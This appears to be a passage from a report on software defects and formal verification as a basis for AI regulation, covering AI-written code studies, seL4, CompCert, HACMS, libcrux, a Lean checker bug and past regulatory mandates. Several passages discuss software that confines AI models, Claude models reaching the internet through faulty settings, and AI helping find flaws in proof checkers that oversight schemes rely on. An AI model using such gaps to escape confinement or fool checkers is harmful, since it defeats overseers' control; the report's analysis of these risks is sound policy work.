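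The aircraft also had an ordinary software defect. An alert was supposed to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but it didn't work on most aircraft because the software enabled it only with an optional display that most airlines hadn't bought. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and decided the fix could wait for a later update. Checking the code against its requirements exposed the mistake, but only after deliveries had begun. Nobody has shown that the alert would have prevented either crash.

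Boeing fixed MCAS by changing its requirements. The system now compares both sensors, acts only once each time they show the nose too high, and can't push harder than the pilots can pull. An AI law that copied only aviation's coding standard would leave out the step responsible for finding mistakes like the original MCAS design. For an AI model with access to real computers, the equivalent step would be to assess, before anyone writes the software that confines the model, what happens when it misjudges a situation.

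### Defects in code written by AI

AI now writes much of the world's new code, but studies of its quality disagree, mainly because they count different things. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one test in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security checks, and a survey of 7,703 public files attributed to AI in which 12.1% had a detectable weakness. Neither number shows whether people would have done better.

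*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 functions written by people in Python, Java and C with versions that three families of AI models wrote from short descriptions of the same functions. The AI versions were about half as long. Static analysis found more security problems, and more severe ones, in the AI code in Python and Java, but in C the human-written code had more of the severe memory-safety problems.

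Most of the models were old by 2026 standards, so the researchers also tested a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks chosen because they tended to produce problems. Its code had defects on about two thirds of these tasks and security findings on about one third. Those rates would be lower on typical tasks. Many findings of this kind are also trivial, such as an unused function parameter.

Studies of real projects are more favourable to AI. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 37,623 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) on the code-sharing site GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025. Programmers undid 11.5% of the accepted changes written by humans within 90 days. For AI agents, the share ranged from 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex to 14.5% for Devin. A search for risky patterns, such as passwords written into the code, found at least one in 2.9% of the agents'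 changes and 4.6% of the human ones.

Two other studies suggest something similar. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs to the changes that introduced them and found mostly insignificant differences between agents and people. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at the last change to a file before a human fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had made that change only a third as often as its share of the project's changes would predict. This measure is crude, since the last change may not have caused the bug, and it ignores bugs that an AI fixed.

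The people in these projects chose which tasks to give to agents and may have kept the hardest ones for themselves. Kraishan notes that the agents may also have received unusually clear instructions. The differences between agents are larger than the difference between agents and people, so a single defect rate for "AI code" wouldn't mean much. These figures give little support to a rule that treats all AI-written code as suspect or to one that exempts it from checks.

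### What a revert rate misses

The best long-term study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company told its engineers to double their output with AI. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The share of changes that were reverts fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

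That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But for catastrophes, what matters is the number of serious defects in use, and at a constant defect rate that number would double whenever output doubled. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all changes rose 1.8-fold.

A revert also requires somebody to notice the problem and choose to undo the change. Programmers often repair a defect with a new change instead, which doesn't affect the revert rate. They can't revert a defect that nobody has found, as with the midpoint error in Java's library. At the company in the study, the share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68% as automated reviewers took over. Any strict rule would have to deal with this bottleneck in human review. He and colleagues say that their measures miss defects, incidents and harm to maintainability. *Debt Behind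 the AI Boom* (2026), which tracked 302,600 AI-written changes in public projects after they were accepted, found this kind of hidden harm to maintainability.

The revert rate also gives every change the same weight. A change that misplaces a button and one that opens a hole in the software that confines a model each count as one revert if someone undoes them, and as a success if nobody does. If an AI-written change left a test environment connected to the internet, the company's figures would count it as a success until a model used the connection and someone reverted the change.

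## How much does formal verification reduce defects?

Revert rates miss defects that nobody has noticed, but a formal proof covers every permitted input. In the best-documented projects, the kinds of defect that a proof rules out have almost vanished from the proved code. The remaining defects are mostly in the specification, the neighbouring unproved code, the tools and the hardware. Nearly all this evidence comes from small programs written by experts, and nobody has run a randomised comparison. The evidence concerns ordinary software, and the closest equivalent in AI is the code that confines a model.

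### Fifteen years of seL4

The microkernel seL4 has the longest record. Its developers finished the first proof of its C code in 2009. *Proof Statistics*, from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built seL4, reports that the kernel then had 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covered 7,500. The developers found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 through testing and student projects before the main verification work began and 144 through verification.

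*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the team spent about two person-years designing and writing the kernel and eleven proving it correct. Eleven person-years of testing would surely have found many of the 144 bugs too, so the counts don't mean that proof finds nine times as many bugs as testing. They do show how many mistakes a skilled team can leave in a short program, in this case about 18 per thousand lines.

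The seL4 project says that nobody since 2009 has found verified code that departs from its specification, despite continuous use and hundreds of tests on every change. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines of ordinary software. At that rate, ordinary software the size of seL4's verified code, roughly 10,000 lines, would contain 10 to 30 bugs.

The same project also maintains unverified versions of the kernel, such as one for several processor cores, and these have had defects. So has every kind of unproved code in the verified versions, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. The developers' skill therefore probably doesn't fully explain the verified code's record. This comparison is better than one between different companies, although the unverified features may be harder to write and the project gives no defect counts.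 The account is the developers' own, but outsiders can check it because the code and proofs are public.

The proofs still don't cover a kernel that runs on several cores at once. That gap would matter more to an AI company, whose servers have many cores, than to the maker of a small drone. Coverage also varies by processor and is growing. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, finished verifying the real-time version for RISC-V processors in June 2026, though Heiser had expected this to take until 2027. In August it completed the proof that the kernel keeps data confidential on 64-bit Arm processors.

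### A compiler that random testing couldn't break

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces does the same thing as the source code. The best evidence about it comes from outside researchers. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If two versions printed different answers, at least one compiler had made a mistake.

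In three years, the testers reported more than 325 compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. This was true of CompCert at first, but Fisher and colleagues explain that its bugs were in the unverified front end and in its model of the hardware. In CompCert's middle stages, which its developer had proved correct, the testers found none of the errors they had found in every other compiler. By early 2011, they had tested CompCert for about six processor-years and could no longer make its latest version produce wrong code. CompCert's front end now has a correctness proof too.

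This is a fairer test than seL4's own record because the same people ran the same tool on every compiler. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the proof, because CompCert also does less to speed up programs than its rivals, which leaves less room for bugs. The code it produces runs about 12% slower than code from GCC, a widely used compiler, at GCC's second optimisation setting.

In 2025, a compiler bug corrupted Claude's choice of words. CompCert's proof rules out this kind of defect, but CompCert compiles C for ordinary processors, not programs for Google's AI chips.

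### Attackers inside a helicopter

Ordinary use and random tests may miss a defect that a determined attacker would find. DARPA, the US defence research agency, addressed this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The programme's vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry two pilots.

DARPA first gave a team of professional attackers six weeks with the unmodified vehicles, along with all the documents and source code. They found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

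Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. In 16 months they produced about 80,000 lines of new code, with proofs that it was memory safe and would discard any message without valid credentials. The attackers again had six weeks and the full source code, but they failed to break in by radio.

For the next round, the researchers installed seL4 on the computer that handled communications and flight plans. One compartment held the security-critical code, and another held Linux and an unverified camera program. The attackers received administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, so they could run any code there. After six weeks, they had not escaped from it or disturbed the flight of either aircraft. In one test, they attacked from inside the compartment while the quadcopter was in the air and destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying.

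*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a similar test on the helicopter in February 2017, with a safety pilot on board. The attack came from rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. It compromised some subsystems, but the pilot never had to touch the controls. In 2013, attackers could have crashed the original version or sent it wherever they wanted.

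The contrast between 2013 and 2017 doesn't isolate the effect of proof. On the quadcopter, the researchers had also replaced the processor, added an operating system and checks on who was sending commands, and rewritten much of the code in a language that prevents memory errors. The quadcopter resisted the attackers even before it had seL4. The test from inside Linux is stronger evidence because it targeted exactly what seL4's developers had proved, that one compartment can't interfere with another unless the configuration allows it.

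The quadcopter tests excluded hardware attacks and jamming, and six weeks is not long for a determined enemy. At the hacking conference DEF CON in 2021, DARPA also invited visitors to steal a drone that ran seL4. Heiser reports that nobody compromised it.

A hostile program with full control of its own compartment is close to what developers fear from an AI model. HACMS also dealt with faulty settings, the problem that had let Claude models reach the internet. An seL4 system like the quadcopter's contains tens of thousands of internal objects and access rights, and one wrong entry could create a security hole. A tool called CAmkES generates them from a short description of the components and their permitted connections. It also generates a proof that the result matches the description, so a reviewer needs to check only the description. But if the description mistakenly allowed an internet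 connection, the proof would still succeed.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs that remained in formally verified systems. They examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which keeps copies of the same data on several computers. Programmers find it very hard to write protocols that keep such copies consistent when messages get lost or a machine crashes.

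The researchers found 16 bugs, but none in the proved protocols, although they searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects each proved program to the network and the disk, two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools.

Verdi's connecting code, for example, assumed that one read from the network always returns a complete request, and the proof was valid under that assumption. Networks often deliver a request in pieces, and when that happened the server crashed.

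IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request only once. If a customer's computer resends a request to withdraw £100 because it never got a reply, a system without that rule could withdraw £200. IronFleet filtered out duplicates, but researchers disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers didn't consider this a bug, because they understood the guarantee differently, but they added a comment to make its limits clear.

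The most alarming bug was in the program that ran IronFleet's verifier. When the underlying prover crashed, the verifier printed its usual summary followed by a message about the crash. The program read only the summary, which showed no errors, so it passed every file, even one containing a false assertion. Running out of memory during verification could therefore have let faulty code pass.

These edges are usually a few hundred lines long, so they are practical to test. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for them that catch 13 of the 16 bugs. A rule that required proof could also require tests like these, with little extra work.

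They also sampled a year of confirmed bug reports from four unverified distributed systems in real use. Only 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols, so perfect proofs of the protocols would have left about 98% of the reported bugs in place. About 70% were in the management tools and in the code that stores data on each machine. A company that verifies only the most difficult part of its software may therefore see little change in its total defects, even if it prevents some of the worst ones.

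### The dispute over libcrux

Cryptographic code is one of the most widely used kinds of proved software. Firefox and Linux both include code from HACL*, a verified library of encryption routines. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes the library's nine years in use. It contains 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and about 1,800 lines of unproved C, just over 1% of the total. The team twice found mistakes in the library's specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unproved C when they ran it on types of computer that the team hadn't tested.

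Bhargavan was defending libcrux, a newer library that his company, Cryspen, develops and has only partly verified. A week earlier, Symbolic Software, a cryptography auditing firm, had published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. Bhargavan replied that the recent bugs were in unverified code, admitted that he had introduced one himself, and said that nobody had found a bug in the verified code.

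Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) appeared the same day and listed two wrong specifications and a false step in a proof. ("CE Labs" is Cryspen.) One of the specifications covered a step in ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys. ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 into a few bits and later expands them again. To expand a single bit, the standard computes (3,329 × bit + 1) / 2 and rounds down, so 0 expands to 0 and 1 expands to 1,665. The specification added 1,664 instead of 1, a number apparently copied from the compression formula. With that number, 0 would expand to 832 and 1 to 2,496.

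The program used the right formula, so a proof that it met this specification should have failed and exposed the mistake. But the build system accepted that proof without checking it, and the documentation listed the module as verified. The false proof step stated that every number in a list of 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, fits into a single bit. It also went unchecked, because the build system skipped slow proofs by default and none of the project's automated checks turned them back on.

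Bhargavan's statement is true in a narrow sense for the two wrong specifications, because the code people ran was correct. That is little help to a customer who relied on the documentation, and a proof that nobody has checked gives no more assurance than a comment in the code.

In *Verification Theatre*, Nadim Kobeissi (2026) of Symbolic Software later raised the count to 13 vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine had caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Two others violated the official standard for ML-DSA, a digital signature method, and Symbolic Software (2026) reports that Cryspen fixed both in March. One of the four errors in specifications or proofs was a false description of how a processor multiplies numbers. The proofs used this description as an axiom, and a checker can accept a proof of anything from a false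 axiom.

Symbolic Software sells audits, so it gains from distrust of verification claims, but Cryspen accepted several of its findings. A copy of Cryspen's advisory in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026) credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the bugs Cryspen fixed. A law requiring verified code could prevent many of these problems by making developers run the proof checker on the exact version they release and publish a list of everything it skipped.

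### Defects in the proof tools

Other recent cases involve Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to find bugs in lean-zip, a file compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct. One of its main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. That theorem alone would also hold for a program that never compressed anything. An AI model ran more than 105 million fuzzing tests and found no memory errors in the program's Lean code. This is partly due to the language, since Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without proofs.

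The tests did find a crash in the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs. They also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that underlies every Lean program and is part of the proof tool's trusted base. To store a block of data, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size. If that size is the largest possible 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read an enormous amount of data into them. This is the same kind of mistake as the binary search midpoint bug, which Bloch had warned about twenty years earlier.

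In July 2026 the proof checker Lean itself turned out to be faulty. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a missing check. Another researcher reduced it to a short proof that false is true, from which any statement can be proved. Lean's developers published a fix an hour after that researcher reported the problem.

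Running a second, independent checker should protect against this, but in this case the main alternative also accepted the disproof, because a week-old version of it had an unrelated bug. Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme relies on a checker that no AI can fool, and these bugs show that AI can already help find flaws in checkers.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's developers responded by adding four more checkers. An AI model wrote one of them under close supervision, along with a proof that this checker is consistent, meaning that it never accepts a proof that false is true. The consistency proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not in the compiler and runtime it depends on. The developers also made a version in Rust, because the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers.

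### What proof cost before AI assistance

People wrote the seL4 proof by hand, taking eleven person-years to verify about 8,500 lines of C. That is roughly 770 lines per person per year, or three or four per working day. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools, and Trustworthy Systems thought that a repeat would take fewer than ten. The proof was expensive, but not absurdly so compared with conventional certification. Trustworthy Systems cites an industry rule of thumb that conventional certification to a high security level costs $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million for a program of this size.

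Fisher and colleagues collected figures for several other systems. The amount of proof per line of code varied about tenfold.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Lines of proof per line of code | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 10,000 | 480,000 | 48 | 13, including writing the kernel |
| certiKOS, which runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 | 1 |
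| A cryptographic routine based on SHA-256 | 407 | 14,400 | 35 | Not given |
| RockSalt, which checks code before a browser runs it | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | Under 2 |

Heiser says that the effort of verifying a system grows with the square of its specification's size. A kernel with a specification ten times as long as seL4's would then need 100 times the effort, or about 1,100 person-years. If engineers could split it into ten independent parts, each the size of seL4, the total would fall to about 110 person-years. Heiser considers that kind of saving highly optimistic, because the separate specifications would almost certainly be longer in total than the single one.

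The effort required depends heavily on the system, according to the survey by Huang and colleagues. CoCon, a program that manages conference papers, took a quarter of a person-year. A British air traffic control system called iFACTS, with 250,000 lines of SPARK, took more than 50 person-years. The software for the Sizewell B nuclear power station took the most of any project in the survey, at 250 person-years.

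Fisher and colleagues advise teams to write the code and its proof together, because programmers can then choose designs that are easy to prove. Existing software is harder to verify, since someone must first work out what each part was supposed to do. A law that applied to the programs AI companies already use would require this harder work. The work can be manageable for a small library. Three people verified curve25519-dalek, a widely used cryptographic library, in five months. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that an AI system later did most of the same work in under half a day.

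### Would other software benefit as much?

Much of what people call formal methods involves little proof, and its effect on defects is less clear. In 1997 Shari Lawrence Pfleeger and Les Hatton studied an information system for London's air traffic controllers. Praxis, which later sold SPARK tools, had specified much of the system in formal language but proved very little about its roughly 200,000 lines of C. Pfleeger and Hatton found no compelling evidence that formal design alone had made the code better than the informally designed code in the same system. Still, the system had fewer than one defect per thousand lines after delivery, which was good for its time. They thought the formal specification might have helped indirectly, by encouraging simple components that were easy to test.

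Praxis reported much lower rates on later projects. Anthony Hall and Roderick Chapman wrote in 2002 that the company had corrected only four faults in the first year of a 100,000-line security system for smart cards, or 0.04 per thousand lines. Praxis had specified this system formally and written its most critical parts in SPARK, but had not proved the whole program. This rate isn't directly comparable with the one anomaly per 250 lines that German's analysts found in SPARK code on aircraft, which is a hundred times higher, because the analysts counted everything suspicious in the program text, while Praxis counted faults that appeared in use and needed a repair.

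None of these studies can show how much better the same team would have done with a proof than without one. To measure that, researchers would have to give many teams the same specification and choose at random which of them had to prove their code. Nobody has paid for such an experiment, probably because proofs like seL4's are so expensive. The teams in the published cases also included some of the world's leading specialists. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide, so an ordinary company legally required to produce proofs would probably do worse.

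The published cases also leave out most failures. Huang and colleagues included only systems that were both verified and put into use, so they would miss a team that gave up halfway or verified a program that was then too slow to sell.

Even so, the near-absence of defects in proved code should carry over to other programs, because it follows from what a proof is. It is much less certain how many programs can have a specification worth proving them against. Of the 32 systems in the survey's main table, 19 are compilers, libraries or parts of operating systems, whose jobs people can state exactly, and none is a machine-learning system. Software that confines a model resembles the operating systems in the table, but a program that grades a model's answers during training usually doesn't, because nobody has written down exactly what a good answer is.

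## What happened when regulators required proof?

Most of the teams behind the proofs described so far did the work voluntarily. But since the 1980s, a few regulators and government buyers have demanded formal methods. The American and British governments required them for broad classes of product, and both later retreated. Narrower requirements, covering a Canadian nuclear station's shutdown software and a driverless metro line in Paris, led to practices that lasted for decades.

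### The Orange Book

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for grading the security of commercial computer systems. The grades rose from D through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. The higher grades were for computers shared by people with different security clearances, where a program might leak secret files to someone not cleared to read them. For A1, a company had to write a formal model of its security rules and a formal specification of the system's top-level design. It then had to show, using both formal and informal arguments, that the design obeyed the rules.

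A1 didn't require proof that the code matched the design. Drafts had included a higher class, A2, that did, but the final version mentioned code proof only as a future possibility. Two specialists in automated proof, Robert Boyer and J Moore, objected in 1985 that a verified design gives no reason to trust a program until someone shows that the program implements it. The security researcher Peter Neumann thought that proving the design was the better investment. He argued that code proofs are irrelevant if the specification is wrong, and that a company would be three or four versions ahead by the time anyone had proved a whole system.

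The department expected companies to start at C2 and work their way up, but few did. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) lists 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including more than one for some products. Only four were at A1. A reference article, *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, gives Honeywell's SCOMP, Aesec's GEMSOS and Boeing's SNS Server as examples of A1 systems. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, also reached A1 in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

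Formal work on the design of LOCK, a secure system built to A1 requirements, found 68% of the flaws detected in the critical security mechanisms and added about 58% to the cost of developing the security-critical software. But in a related programme, the Standard Mail Guard, only 14% of all detected flaws were of a kind that formal methods could have caught.

Customers weren't willing to pay for formal verification. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP and never broke even. When it considered a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over a B3 rating, so the company dropped the formal verification.

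The best-known project to fail was the VAX security kernel, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) conceived in 1981 to let people with different clearances share one of its VAX computers. A prototype was running by 1984, but full trials with customers began only in late 1989. By then the VAX model it ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer ones, and many customers had moved from shared computers to individual workstations. DEC had also left out support for Ethernet, the usual way to connect office computers, to save time. American export controls would probably have blocked many foreign sales, even to NATO allies.

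DEC cancelled the kernel in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, decided that sales would never cover the cost of fixing these problems. The kernel had done well in the trials, and its developers thought it could earn an A1 rating, although they never finished its formal specification. The government had weakened demand by asking for strong security when it invited bids and then waiving the requirement.

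In 1985 John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory also questioned the security rules themselves. He described an imaginary computer that responds to any request by lowering every user and file to the lowest security level, and argued that it would satisfy the main theorem of the standard security model while protecting nothing. Researchers disagree about whether this refutes the model.

From 1987 the government focused on "C2 by '92", a campaign to get agencies to use C2 systems, which needed no proof. In 1999 an international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book. Its top level, EAL7, requires a formal specification and a formal design. Products that have reached it include data diodes, simple devices that let information flow in only one direction. In 2014 the American branch gave up broad evaluations of operating systems because the security benefit didn't justify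 the cost, and it now tests specific features.

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good. He notes that when outsiders began hunting for vulnerabilities in the late 1990s, evaluated products fared no better than others. That is weak evidence about A1, because 61 of the 76 evaluations were at B1 or below, where the criteria didn't require proof.

### Defence Standard 00-55 and the helicopter project

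Britain's Ministry of Defence went further in April 1991 with an interim version of Defence Standard 00-55. The standard required safety-critical software to have a formal specification and design, and formal arguments linking the specification to the design and the design to the code. Suppliers complained that this was unrealistic with the technology of the time.

King, Hammond and colleagues (2000) describe SHOLIS in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* and believe it was the first project completed under the 1991 version. The system advises a ship's crew on whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. It compares sensor readings with the limits for each type of helicopter and sounds an alarm when conditions exceed them. Praxis wrote the software in SPARK, with about 27,000 lines of declarations and statements. Engineers wrote about 150 proofs by hand about the specification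 and design. SPARK's tools generated about 9,000 claims to prove for the code, roughly two thirds of them to rule out errors such as overflow or division by zero. The tools proved 6,800 of the claims automatically.

The team recorded about 330 faults and how much of the project's 19 person-years went into each phase. The ratio in the table is each phase's share of the faults divided by its share of the effort.

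| Phase of checking | Share of faults found | Share of effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the specification and design | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| Tests of the whole system | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Tests of parts working together | 1.25% | 1% | 1.3 |
| Proofs about the code | 5.25% | 4.5% | 1.2 |
| Acceptance tests | 1.25% | 1.5% | 0.8 |
| Tests of single units | 15.75% | 25% | 0.6 |

Programmers found the other 39% of the faults in other phases, mostly while designing and writing the code. Together, the proofs took 7% of the effort and found about 21% of the faults, while these tests took 37% of the effort and found about 40%. Proof found nearly three times as many faults for the same effort.

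The ratios overstate how well the proofs about the specification did, because those proofs came first, when there were more easy faults to find. They understate the proofs about the code, which came after much of the testing was done. A fairer comparison is with a separate team that spent similar effort writing tests from the same specification at the same time. That team found four faults in the specification, while the engineers doing the proofs found 50. Some of those 50 came from close reading rather than logic, because an engineer building a proof had to work out exactly what the specification meant and sometimes saw that the meaning was wrong.

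Proof and testing also each caught faults that the other missed. One code proof failed because a path through the program broke a safety condition, and a developer then put the system into an invalid state by pressing a few buttons on the test machine. Tests found faults in two critical calculations with fractional numbers, which SPARK's tools couldn't analyse precisely enough. King and colleagues didn't compare how serious the faults were, and three of the four authors worked for Praxis, which sold the tools. Still, SHOLIS is good evidence that a competent team could meet the 1991 standard at a tolerable cost.

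The ministry didn't review any of the proofs, though a separate team at Praxis checked them. A regulator that demands proofs without examining them relies on the supplier's honesty and skill, much as it would with test reports.

The 1997 version of the standard still required formal methods for the most critical software, but it also covered less critical software, for which it allowed lighter requirements. In 2004 the ministry replaced it with a new version of another standard, 00-56, which was goal-based and required a safety case. In the 2010s the ministry reused the number 00-55 for a standard that lets contractors use civil standards such as DO-178C.

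### A nuclear station waits for its licence

The Darlington nuclear station near Toronto has two independent systems for shutting down each reactor in an emergency. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. They were the first in Canada to rely entirely on software to determine when to shut down a reactor. In 1982 the national regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, told the operator, Ontario Hydro, that it had no objection in principle.

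By 1987 the board doubted that anyone could review the finished code, and hired the computer scientist David Parnas to advise it. Parnas recommended a redesign. Ontario Hydro refused, because its tests had revealed no safety problem and a rewrite might introduce new mistakes. In 1989 the two sides agreed on a mathematical inspection, in which Ontario Hydro and the company that had built the software would have to show that the code did everything in its specification and nothing else.

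One team turned the written requirements into tables that gave the correct output for every possible input. A second team independently made similar tables from the code, and a third compared the two sets. For example, if the reactor was required to shut down when pressure reached 100, but the code shut it down only above 100, the requirements table would show "shut down" at exactly 100 and the code table would show "keep running". The comparison would expose the difference even if no test had used that value.

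The teams did all this by hand, using Microsoft Excel to lay out the tables. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) puts the effort at 35 person-years for some 26,000 lines of code, about three times the effort seL4's proof took. Ontario Hydro hired Alan Wassyng, a contractor, for six weeks, and he stayed for nearly ten months.

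The inspection cost about C$4 million, a quarter of the price of the shutdown computers. Craigen and colleagues estimate that problems with the shutdown software also delayed the licence by at least two or three months, and perhaps a year, at C$20 million a month in interest. That comes to between C$40 million and C$240 million, whereas Ontario Hydro had hoped to save C$1 million by using software. But Parnas pointed out that the station also had trouble with vibration and bearings, so the software may not have been the only cause of the delay.

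People involved disagreed about the benefit. Parnas said the inspection found a major error, caused by ambiguous documentation, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Ontario Hydro said nobody had found a safety problem. Kelly, a retired employee, says in his account of the work, *Parnas Tables*, that it cost more than $30 million "with no increase in safety". He complains that the process ignored real risks such as the compiler and timing. His cost figures are much higher than the survey's and are partly based on a rough multiplication of staff, hours and pay.

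The board allowed full power in February 1990 but told Ontario Hydro to redesign the software, because nobody could safely change it without repeating the whole inspection. This time Ontario Hydro and the board worked out the rules in advance. In *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011) explain that engineers wrote the new requirements and design as mathematical tables. They then verified the design against the requirements and the code against the design, which was easier than verifying the code directly against the requirements. The engineers also listed the changes they expected and designed the program so that each would affect only one part of it.

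The regulator no longer needed to inspect everything. It checked the people and the process, then chose part of the finished software for a detailed walkthrough. Since the developers couldn't predict which part it would choose, they had to do all of the work properly. Wassyng and colleagues reported in 2011 that the method had held up over time. They aren't neutral, since they helped develop it, but the company had kept using it even though its first experience was expensive.

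### Paris metro line 14

Line 14, which opened in 1998, was the first driverless line in the Paris metro. The customer, the public transport operator RATP, required a proof of the line's software; no statute did. Atelier B's *The big picture* (2021) links RATP's choice to an automatic metro line in Lyon, whose control software had budget and schedule problems. RATP, the French railways and a research institute also helped make such proofs achievable by supporting a five-year, €3 million programme to improve the proof tools.

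With the B method, engineers start from an abstract model of what the software must do and add detail in steps. They might first require that the doors open only when the train is standing at a platform, and later define "standing" by a speed reading. At each step, a tool generates the statements they must prove to show that the new model does only what the previous one allowed. Once they have proved them all, another tool translates the final model into code.

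For line 14, about 110,000 lines of models became 86,000 lines of Ada. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created the B method, counted 27,800 statements to prove. Tools proved about 92% of them automatically, and people proved the rest in about seven person-months.

CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes an RATP official who called the software "almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY has also reported that nobody found a bug after the proof was finished, in testing or in service. By Heiser's rule of thumb, ordinary software of that size would contain roughly 90 to 260 bugs. CLEARSY sells the B tools, so it has an interest in reporting success, but failures on a busy metro line would be hard to hide.

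Other railways followed. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, describes a project with 158,000 lines of Ada and 43,610 statements to prove, of which only 3.3% needed human help. According to the post, the software on board the trains of New York's Canarsie line is larger than all of line 14's safety-critical software. RATP also remained committed to formal methods, and *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (2017), by Bonvoisin, its head of safety engineering, reviews that work.

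### Why the narrow demands lasted

| Precedent | Who made the demand | What developers had to prove | Known cost | What became of the demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, class A1 | US Department of Defense | The design obeys the security rules | 58% more for LOCK's critical software | Replaced in 1999 |
| Defence Standard 00-55 | UK Ministry of Defence | The design meets the specification, and the code meets the design | 7% of SHOLIS's effort | Replaced by a goal-based rule in 2004 |
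| Darlington | Canada's nuclear regulator | The code does what its specification says and nothing else | 35 person-years, plus months of delay | Became a lasting company standard |
| Paris line 14 | RATP, as customer | The code meets an abstract model | About seven person-months of manual proof, plus modelling | RATP and other railways kept using formal methods |

A reactor's shutdown system and a metro's train control do jobs that change little over the years, so the engineers could write a stable specification and reuse most of a proof after a change. Each project also had one customer or regulator that could refuse the product. By contrast, DEC was selling a general-purpose system to many customers who could buy something cheaper, and its hardware became outdated during the work.

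A single powerful buyer isn't enough to keep such a rule in place, though. The Ministry of Defence could refuse any product, and it still gave up its rule. It bought everything from ship systems to American transport aircraft, often from suppliers that had already written their software to another standard. SHOLIS had a narrow function and met the 1991 rule, but the ministry needed a rule that also suited its other purchases.

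Canada's regulator had so few companies to license that it could work out the details with them. Frontier AI developers are also few, which would help a regulator, but they change their software far more often than a nuclear operator does. Software that confines a model could come close to the successful cases if its developers limited what it did and rarely changed it.

### Too early, or wrong in principle?

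One explanation for the retreats is that the rules came too early. In the early 1980s, a trained specialist could verify perhaps two to six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. The Department of Defense dropped A2 from its plans because the tools couldn't handle programs as large as a security kernel. With good software, Darlington's teams would have needed far fewer people. On this view, governments should try again once proofs take little work, which AI may soon make possible.

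But lack of technology can't be the whole explanation. By 2004, SHOLIS had met the British standard and line 14 had been running for six years, yet the ministry still moved away from prescribing formal methods. And the VAX kernel failed mainly because too few customers wanted it. Better proof tools might have got it to market sooner, but they wouldn't have created demand for its security rules.

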